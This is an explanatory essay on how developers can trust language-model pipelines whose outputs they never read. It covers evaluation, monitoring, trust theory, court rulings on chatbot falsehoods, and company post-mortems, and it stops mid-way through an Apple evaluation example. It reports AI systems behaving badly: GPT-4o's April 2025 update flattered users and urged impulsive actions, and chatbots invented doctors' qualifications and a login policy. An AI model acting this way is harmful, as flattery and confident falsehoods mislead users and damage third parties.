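# Trusting language-model pipelines whose outputs the prompt author never sees

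## What changes when the author of a prompt does not see its outputs?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Most people know these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, where the person who writes the prompt also reads the reply. Software companies also build the models into products. A developer writes a set of instructions once, leaving a gap for material that will arrive later. Each time somebody uses the product, code fills the gap and sends the whole prompt to the model, and the developer may never read the reply.

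People in a chat don't have to foresee every problem with a prompt, because they can read the output and ask for changes. Somebody who wants ideas for a talk can type one careless line, see that the list leans too far towards one topic, ask for a better balance and then ask for bullet points. Fore (2025), in *3 AI prompts you can use to be more successful at work*, reports that Amanda Askell, a prompting expert at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sometimes goes back and forth with the model hundreds of times in 15 minutes. Ordinary users also go back and forth, but less intensively. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out longer tasks by itself, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, but the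 person who wrote that prompt still gets the post and can throw it away.

A developer who writes a prompt for a product can't follow up when an output is bad, so the instructions have to settle in advance what should happen when the input is empty, in another language, or ten times longer than usual. The Decoder's *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting* summarises a roundtable of Anthropic's prompting staff, who advised developers to get the common cases right first and then write instructions for edge cases and unexpected inputs. They also described improving a prompt by running it, checking the output, adjusting the prompt, and repeating the process. A developer can work this way until release. After that, the inputs come from strangers, and the checking stops unless somebody has arranged for it to continue.

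### The parties and the pipeline

Suppose a software firm sells online shops a tool that summarises support emails. When a shop's support agent opens a customer's email, the tool shows three fields beside it: what the customer wants, which product the email is about, and how urgent the matter is. The prompt author is the person at the software firm who wrote the instructions. The support agent is the end user, who provides input for the prompt and receives the output. The model provider is a third company, which trains the model and usually runs it.

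Anthropic makes nearly the same distinctions in its document on how Claude should behave. It names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its platform, and the "users" of what they build. It distinguishes them from people whose interests matter but who give no instructions, such as the shop's customer in the example, who wrote the email, never sees the summary, and may wait an extra week because of it.

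The pipeline is the chain of steps that turns the email into the three fields. Code first strips out signatures and quoted replies, and a retrieval step looks up the customer's recent orders. Code then inserts the email and the orders into the prompt template, the fixed text with marked gaps, and sends the result to the model. The template may include an instruction to reason about the email first and then answer in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read. Finally, code finds the JSON, discards the reasoning and sends the fields to the agent's screen.

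Any of these steps can spoil the summary. If the clean-up code cuts off the paragraph that contains the complaint, even a flawless model will leave the complaint out of its summary. The discarded reasoning may also have been the only place where a reader would have noticed the mistake.

### Four reasons why outputs go unread

The most obvious reason a prompt's author does not see its outputs is that there are too many to read. A prompt that summarises support calls for a large call centre can run thousands of times an hour. If it produced 3,000 summaries an hour, and each took a minute to compare with its original, the firm would need 50 people reading without a break. Business use is also more repetitive than chat. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks accounted for 32% of business customers' traffic through its API, which software uses to call the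 model, compared with 24% of use on the Claude.ai chat site. This is consistent with a few templates running repeatedly, although one task can cover many different prompts.

Privacy rules can stop a prompt's author from seeing its outputs even when there are few of them. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files for other people to use. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that "GPT builders cannot view individual conversations", so a teacher who builds a GPT for thirty pupils cannot see what it tells them. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, with December 11, 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise workspaces. The problem will remain, since any firm that handles medical or legal text may have to promise its customers the same privacy.

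Sometimes the output never leaves the end user's device. Apple (2025) opened the language model on its devices to app developers through its Foundation Models framework. The model is small, with about 3 billion parameters, and Apple recommends it for tasks such as summarising and extracting facts from text rather than as a chatbot for general knowledge. An app can use it to summarise a message on the user's phone without contacting a server. The developer sees the summary only if the app sends a copy back, and many developers choose local processing to avoid sending that data.

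In other products, another program reads the output. With the guided generation feature in Apple's framework, the developer defines a data structure in the programming language Swift, and the system forces the model's output to fit it so that the rest of the app can use the result like any other value. Apple says this gives strong guarantees about format, but it does not guarantee that the content is correct. In the support tool, code might sort the agent's queue by the urgency field. If the model labels a report of a smoking battery "low", the label is valid, so the code puts the email at the bottom of the queue without anyone having read the label.

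These reasons often occur together, and they leave prompt authors with different amounts to go on.

| What the prompt author can see | Example | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs: every input and output | The support tool, if the shops allow the firm to store everything | Whatever nobody has time to read |
| Samples: some of the inputs and outputs | 200 summaries that the firm draws at random each week | Rare failures that happen to fall outside the sample |
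| Aggregates only: counts and rates, without the text | The share of summaries that support agents edit | Whether any particular summary was right |
| Nothing | An app that runs Apple's model on the phone and reports nothing back | Everything that happens after release |

The parties to a conversation also differ in how much of it they can see. In workspaces that an organisation manages, OpenAI makes conversations with GPTs available through its Compliance Platform, so a record can exist that the person who wrote the instructions cannot open. Model providers may study use in aggregate. Anthropic continuously samples some conversations and has a classifier label what each one produced, a privacy-preserving method that yields totals instead of transcripts. The company found through this method that 17% of conversations in its chat products mainly produced an explanation, but this figure does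 not measure how many of the explanations were correct.

### Why an ordinary test is not enough

Programmers have long shipped software whose results they never look at. Nobody at a payroll company, for example, reads every payslip. Programmers can work this way largely because of unit tests, which run a piece of code on a fixed input and compare the result with a stored answer. If the two match, the programmer can expect them to match on later runs.

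Testing software against stored correct outputs works when the same input always gives the same output and the tester knows which output is right. Neither condition holds for language models, as Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* shows with an invented web application called ThemeBuilder. A user enters a company's name, description, audience and desired tone, and a server passes these to a model, which returns a motto and a colour palette as JSON. Submitting the same form twice may produce two different mottos, because the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text and the software picks among them partly by chance. Nobody can store the correct motto for a coffee company in advance, because there are many good ones.

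ThemeBuilder's developers like what they see in early trials. Then internal testers report broken palettes, and each fix seems to introduce two new bugs. One person reports a toxic output that nobody can reproduce. It could be a freak event or something that happens once in every thousand runs, and the developers can't tell which by looking at a few more outputs. A small number of runs can also miss less dramatic faults. If the support tool misreads a certain email one time in ten, a test that runs that email once will pass nine times in ten.

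Reducing a model's randomness makes repeated runs more alike, which helps with debugging. But customers will still write emails that no test contained, and an email can still have more than one acceptable answer.

Some conventional checks still work. Code can confirm that the JSON has three fields and that the urgency is one of the permitted values. Checking whether the summary is faithful to the email requires what developers call an evaluation, or eval, which is a repeatable procedure that runs the pipeline on chosen inputs and scores the outputs. The chosen inputs are the test set, and some may come with reference answers. The grader, which scores the outputs, can be a person, a piece of code or another language model. An evaluation measures how many outputs meet a standard, rather than whether one output matches an expected answer, so its result is usually a proportion. Apple provides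 an Evaluations framework for app developers, and Anthropic places a course on prompt evaluations directly after its course on writing prompts for real products.

Most evaluation happens before release, on inputs the developer selected. Monitoring measures how the pipeline behaves after release, on whatever inputs it receives. How much monitoring is possible depends on the product's row in the table.

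### Reliance and warranted trust

When the software firm switches its tool on for a thousand shops, it relies on the tool, whether or not it trusts it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review of how people work with automatic systems, treats reliance as behaviour and trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. A firm may rely on a tool it doubts because a deadline leaves it no choice, and an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it. *Trust Us*, a later model of trust in AI, adds a step between trust and reliance, in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive and form an intention to rely or hold back. The firm could therefore let its tool write summaries but not issue refunds, while holding the same opinion of the tool in both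 cases.

It is fairly normal to trust something without seeing its outputs. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". They report that the most widely accepted definition of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who describe a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". The danger is that people can trust a system they don't observe whether or not anything justifies that trust. Lee and See use the term "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do, and one of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

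Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for), and note that people infer one kind from another. A prompt author who sees no outputs has little current information about performance, and so has to infer it from the wording of the prompt or the provider's reputation. The wording is weak evidence of performance. Zack Witten of Anthropic, quoted by Fore, has noticed that people write "think step by step" in a prompt and then fail to check whether the model does it. Authors who know what their instructions ask for can easily feel that they also know the results.

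In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning a stated behaviour, if it is capable of keeping to it. Trust in the system is warranted if that capability causes the trust. To test this, they imagine changing the capability and ask whether the trust would change too. Someone who trusts a system because of its attractive interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the predictions are excellent.

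Suppose someone replaced the model behind the support tool with a worse one overnight. If the prompt author, who doesn't see the outputs, would be just as confident in the morning, that confidence was never warranted. Models do get replaced in practice. When a model is no longer available, OpenAI automatically moves the GPTs that use it to a similar current one.

Trust can be appropriate, meaning that it matches what a system can do, without being warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes this distinction, though it suggests that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate. A prompt author with a good model may be confident in it without evidence and still be right. That might be enough for a product that runs once, but if it runs every day for years, on changing inputs and sometimes on changing models, only luck keeps the author's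 confidence in line with what the product can do.

A prompt author who cannot watch the system at work can reach warranted trust mainly through what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust, which comes from observed behaviour and amounts to "trust in the evaluation scheme". For a scheme to deserve that trust, they say, the test data must be accurate and representative, the world that produced the data must not have shifted much since, and a good score must imply that the system can keep to the contract. They also note that test sets are less realistic than data from actual use, whose contents nobody controls, but that a developer can design them to test a particular contract. A prompt author with no access to outputs has lost most of the data from actual use and relies heavily on test sets.

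Jacovi and colleagues define trust as requiring that the person who trusts be at risk, and they have in mind an individual user. That definition fits awkwardly here because the risk is shared. If the support tool fails, the prompt author may lose a client, but the support agent gives the wrong answer and the customer goes without a refund. The agent has no test results and depends on the prompt author's judgement, an arrangement that Jacovi and colleagues call evaluation by proxy. The prompt author therefore needs grounds for trust that would satisfy the people with more to lose.

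### Trust as a checkable claim

Jacovi and colleagues argue that talk of trust in AI is incomplete until the contract is explicit. "We trust our summariser" contains no contract, so no evidence could refute it. A testable version would be "On inputs of this kind, failures of this kind stay below this rate, and we would notice a change within this time."

For the support tool, the firm might claim that fewer than 1 in 200 summaries of English-language emails to clothing shops omit or misstate what the customer wants (*p* < 0.005), and that it would find out within three days if that rate doubled from 0.005 to 0.01. Here *p* is the probability that the pipeline produces such a summary when run once on an email of this kind, drawn at random from those that arrive. Because *p* averages over both the emails and the model's own variability, it includes failures on emails that always fail and on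 those that fail one time in ten.

Each part of the claim limits its scope. Results on clothing shops are poor evidence about pharmacies, and results in English are poor evidence about German. The kind of failure matters because one overall score can combine clumsy sentences with safety complaints that the tool labelled "low". A firm that could accept a clumsy sentence in 1 summary out of 200 might want a far lower rate of mislabelled complaints, so it would make two claims and test them separately. In Lee and See's terms, trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

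The failure rate lets the firm estimate how many people are affected. If the shops receive 40,000 emails a month, a rate of 1 in 200 means 200 bad summaries a month, and the firm has to decide whether that is acceptable. The time limit restricts how many extra bad summaries accumulate if the rate rises. If the rate doubles, a three-day delay means about 20 extra bad summaries, and a month's delay means 200.

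An evaluation before release can support the part of the claim about the rate. The part about noticing a change requires a signal that continues after release, so this is where the degree of visibility matters most. A firm with full logs can grade a fresh sample every day. The developer of an app that runs on the phone and reports nothing back can still rerun the test set whenever Apple updates its model, and would catch a fault that the update introduced. But the test set would keep giving the same good score even if users began sending the app a different kind of message.

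## How do failures reach users without the author noticing?

In ordinary software, many failures are easy to detect. A program that tries to open a missing file stops with an error message, and a web server that can't find a page returns a code that its operators can count. A false sentence from a language model produces no such error. The request succeeds, the text arrives in the expected format, and the log records a completed call. If the support tool summarizes a demand for a refund as a request for an exchange, the summary is as short and fluent as a correct one. The support agent could find the mistake only by reading the customer's email, which the tool is meant to spare them from doing.

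The prompt author therefore often learns of a wrong output from somebody outside the company, and sometimes from a lawyer.

### A false answer from accurate sources

Aesthetify, a German company that sells cosmetic treatments, put a chatbot on its website to answer visitors' questions and book appointments. Its two managing directors are doctors, but neither is a certified specialist in plastic surgery. On April 3, 2025, somebody asked the chatbot whether they were. According to the 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the chatbot answered yes, described them as knowledgeable and experienced, and offered an appointment. In response to two more questions, it called them "specialist in aesthetic medicine" and "specialist in aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany.

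Accurate source material did not prevent this. The company said the chatbot worked only from its website texts and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors at the clinic held the plastic surgery title. The model may have attributed a real qualification to the wrong people, though the court did not establish the cause.

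In court, Aesthetify argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers and so had no reason to guard against them. The judges disagreed. They reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the surgeon is a specialist, and that a careful business would have expected the chatbot to hallucinate a plausible but false answer. The law firm HÄRTING, in its summary of the judgment, is more sympathetic to operators, who it says can hardly foresee every response and will probably learn of a breach only from the faulty output. A prompt author can test the likely questions, and should have done so here, but users will always ask others. The court left open whether a company is also liable for false replies that a user provokes with a loaded question.

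The company found out from a consumer association's warning letter, sent on April 10, a week after the exchange. It immediately switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor) and a filter to keep that word out of the replies. These changes dealt with the complaint, but a visitor can still ask about a doctor's training without using the word.

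### Users as the alarm

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of the reply. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024).

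Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later a flight back. A phone call to the airline on the first day did not expose the chatbot's error. The representative estimated the reduced fare at about $380 for each flight, and there is no evidence that the deadline came up. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17 and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. This was almost three months after the reply, and it might have taken even longer without the screenshot.

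Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, so the chatbot may have been an older, scripted system rather than a language model. The case is better evidence about who is responsible for automated answers than about how language models fail.

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, an AI programming assistant from the company Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam", which was a bot. As Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes it as calling one device per subscription "a core security feature". No such policy existed. The customer posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, other users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and the company's cofounder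 Michael Truell corrected the record on Reddit.

In later comments included in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, Truell attributes the logouts to a race condition on slow connections. A race condition is a bug whose effects depend on which of two operations finishes first. The bot had therefore presented a bug as a deliberate rule, so customers who believed it had no reason to report the problem. Cursor's customers are programmers with busy public forums, and they quickly publicized the contradiction. A company whose customers don't talk to each other could lose them one at a time without learning why. Cursor has since labelled the AI replies in its email support and refunded the customer who publicized the problem.

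Sometimes a failure harms someone other than the user. For certain searches, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above search results, falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies, and none of the linked sources made the connection. A reader who knew nothing about the publishers had little reason to doubt the summary, and would more likely have avoided them than complained to Google. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and went to court when its response was inadequate.

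### Who answers for an unseen output?

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

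Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody controlled the individual answers. The Hamm court accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference, because the company had chosen to run the chatbot and could set the limits within which it worked. The quick repair counted against Aesthetify because it showed that the company could easily have prevented the false answers before launch. Aesthetify was also responsible for the contractor that set up the chatbot. A business that shows outputs to the public, such as a shop that buys the support tool, may therefore be liable for a prompt that another firm wrote.

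Google and Aesthetify both argued that people know AI makes mistakes and can check its answers. The Munich court replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. The Hamm judges went further and held that many consumers place particular trust in computer-generated answers. They cited no study, but observed that a company probably wouldn't have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

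Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, compares these two rulings with 2025 decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees German courts converging on the same result through different statutes. He argues that a company's board can be accountable for individual outputs it doesn't understand, provided it controls the system that produces them. A prompt author is in much the same position.

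The law is not settled. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal too. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that neither the Hamm case nor the Canadian one involved a major incident or a high-level court, and that no similar case appeared to have reached a decision in the United States. However, California has passed AB 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

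These rules give a company different reasons to test. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a record of sensible testing might have helped it. Under the Hamm court's main reasoning, the false answers were the company's own conduct, so good testing would have helped only by preventing them.

### Changes the prompt author may not see

Some failures begin with a recent change, which may look harmless or happen in software that the prompt author doesn't control. Nobody has suggested that a recent change caused the Air Canada, Cursor or Aesthetify chatbot failures.

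A model reads all the instructions in a prompt together, so adding one can change how it follows the others. Suppose the support tool's prompt asks for summaries that mention every product in the email, and its makers then add a 20-word limit to fit a small screen. Most emails concern one product, so the model can follow both instructions. If a customer writes about four products, the summary has to leave something out, and that may be the complaint. A test set of short emails would not reveal the problem.

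The provider can also replace the model or change the serving software, which chooses a server for each request and turns the model's calculations into text, while the prompt stays the same. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* that listed three of its API services as affected. The first update gave no cause. A developer who read it would have known that the product might have a problem, but not whether any outputs were wrong or which ones.

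Three detailed post-mortems (companies' written accounts of their own failures) from OpenAI and Anthropic trace such changes from release to repair. Both companies have more tests, engineers and users than nearly any prompt author.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

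The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals are scores that OpenAI uses in training to make some kinds of reply more likely and others less likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

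The combined model then went through the usual review. OpenAI ran offline evaluations on existing test sets, covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing the results with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. In hands-on sessions, some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues, but no evaluation in its release process measured sycophancy.

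The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI had also used ratings of the same kind in training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to produce.

OpenAI gave encouraging numbers more weight than its testers' vague unease and released the model, starting on Thursday, April 24 and finishing on Friday. Staff watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

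In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the people who had tried the model. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but it doesn't mean that a tester's unease should always stop a release. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt that something was off about an update that turned out to be fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable their warnings are.

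### Anthropic's three serving bugs, August to September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that degraded Claude's replies even though the model itself did not change. The bugs were in the software around the model, which Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. As a result, some people received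 one poor reply after another, but most noticed nothing.

A fault at this level is hard to find by testing. Suppose the wrong servers spoiled one in five of the replies they handled. An evaluation with 1,000 requests would then contain about eight misrouted requests and one or two extra bad replies, which could easily be mistaken for random variation. This assumes the evaluation uses the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors.

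On August 25, Anthropic introduced the second bug, a configuration error on servers with Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to fragments of text that should almost never appear, so an English reply could contain a Thai greeting, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

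The third bug affected how the software finds the most probable candidates for the next fragment of text. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that the most probable candidate sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and ranked different candidates first. Its engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025 they deployed a rewrite meant to fix the cause, and removed the workaround as unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. Once it was removed, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

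Before releasing changes, Anthropic ordinarily ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, tested the changes by hand, and deployed them to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a damaged system can still reach the right final answer on a test.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Even when they jumped on August 29, it did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so it was in much the same position as a prompt author who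 cannot open the logs. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on September 4, thirty days after the bug appeared, and rolled out the fix to all of its own platforms by September 16.

A firm that ran its support tool on Sonnet 4 during those weeks could have gotten worse summaries without changing its prompt, and it would not have found the cause in its own records.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

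In the Claude Code case, Anthropic both wrote the prompt and provided the model. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three product changes, none of which affected the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model in Claude Code reasons before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company changed it back to high.

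The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so the model can use it at later steps. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the code cleared it at every later turn of that session. Claude kept working with less and less access to the reasons for its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and use its tools oddly.

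This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a quick test would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

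Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewing tool again. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the company already knew which change to examine, and it didn't report how many false alarms the newer model would raise on code that works.

The third change most resembles a prompt author's ordinary work. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls (when the model runs a command or opens a file) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Staff tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt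 to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line in a simpler prompt might not have revealed the problem.

The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look vague and contradictory. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems through its own use or its evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, although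 the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified.

### The three accounts compared

| Change | What the checks found before release | What they missed | How the company noticed | From release to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Good evaluation scores; A/B users liked it; some testers uneasy | Sycophancy, which no release evaluation measured | Early use and user feedback | 4 days to the start of the rollback |
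| Claude: routing error | No decline that matched the later complaints | A fault in 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first | User complaints, then an investigation | 30 days to the first fix |
| Claude: stray characters | The same | Rare corrupted text on one type of server | The same investigation | 8 days |
| Claude: lost candidates | The same | A fault that came and went with batch size | The same investigation; later reports about Opus 3 | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
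| Claude Code: less reasoning | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | How much users would mind | User complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code: caching bug | No fault in code reviews, unit tests or end-to-end tests | Sessions idle for over an hour | User complaints, then an investigation | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | No regressions in weeks of testing | A 3% drop on an evaluation outside the original set | Broader evaluations during the investigation | 4 days |

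Both companies tested before every release, and most of the tests worked as designed. OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, but the company also needed to know whether the replies were good for them. The tests that missed the caching bug covered fresh sessions but not idle ones. The lower reasoning setting was a different sort of failure, because Anthropic's evaluations did detect a loss of quality. The company misjudged how its users would weigh that loss against speed, and more test cases would not have corrected that.

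These seven bad changes don't show how often testing succeeds, because companies write post-mortems about failures that reached users and drew complaints. They usually publish nothing when a test stops a bad change. OpenAI, for example, had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but its post-mortem doesn't give the number of candidates its tests had rejected. Companies also can't write about failures nobody has noticed. A failure that stayed hidden for a year could not appear in the table, so the table doesn't show that failures are normally noticed within five weeks.

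The repair times are probably optimistic for most prompt authors, because nearly all the complaints came from people who read the replies as they arrived and could compare them with last week's. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that quality drops in automated pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". In the support tool, where code sorts the queue by the urgency label, the first sign of trouble could be a customer who writes again a week later to ask why nobody has replied.

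## How do developers decide what counts as a good output?

Developers have to write down what counts as a failure before they can measure a failure rate. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 had no criterion for sycophancy, and a sycophantic model passed them. Most teams start with a goal too vague to test. The firm behind the support tool may want its summaries to be "accurate and helpful", but two people grading the same summary by those words alone can easily disagree. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, quotes an employee who said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", a question that had started many arguments.

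### Reading outputs and naming the errors

A common way to get from a wish to something testable is error analysis. The prompt author runs the pipeline on a first batch of inputs, reads each output beside its input, and writes a short note on anything that looks wrong. The notes can be untidy. After a few dozen outputs the same complaints start to recur, and the author can sort them into groups, name each group and write a criterion for it. For the support tool, the result might look like this:

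| Note on a summary | Group | Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Says exchange, but she wants her money back" | Wrong request | The summary states what the customer asks for | Scoring guide |
| "He wrote in capitals, so it says urgent" | Urgency follows tone | The urgency reflects what happens if nobody replies soon | Scoring guide |
| "Product isn't in any of her orders" | Invented product | The product appears in the email or in the customer's orders | Code |
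| "Urgency is 'medium-high'" | Invalid label | The urgency is one of the permitted values | Code |

The invalid label is a natural case for an assertion, a single condition that an output either meets or fails. Where the answer depends on meaning, the author can write a scoring guide, or rubric, that describes what earns each score. A person can apply the rubric, and so can a language model, which is then called a model judge. Apple's *Meet the Evaluations framework*, a June 2026 session for app developers, suggests using code for anything that code can measure and a model judge for anything you can only describe in words. Nahar and colleagues found Microsoft teams using model judges even to check the syntax of generated code, which ordinary software can do exactly.

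Some groups of errors may come from a gap in the prompt, such as a missing definition of "urgent". Adding a one-sentence definition may remove most of those errors. The criterion is still worth keeping, because a later change to the prompt or the model could bring them back.

### Apple's book tags

In Apple's session, two presenters take one small feature of Book Tracker, a demonstration app for keeping a personal library, through several rounds of this process. When a reader reviews a book, an on-device model turns the review into tags for browsing. The presenters start by trying it on two reviews. For *Pride and Prejudice* it returns nine tags, more than they expected. One is the book's title, and some have several words, which would cause layout problems in the app. For *Dracula* it returns seven, including some literary genres, and they want more like those. They end up with five expectations: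 a sensible number of tags, no multi-word tags, at least one genre, relevance to the book, and usefulness for browsing.

Their first assertion requires between three and eight tags, and they set a target pass rate of 80%. *Dracula* passes and *Pride and Prejudice* fails, for a pass rate of 50%. They then use guided generation to make the model return between three and eight tags. Every output now passes, but every output also has exactly eight tags. The same happens when they test the feature on all the reviews in their library, so a one-sentence review gets as many tags as one with several paragraphs.

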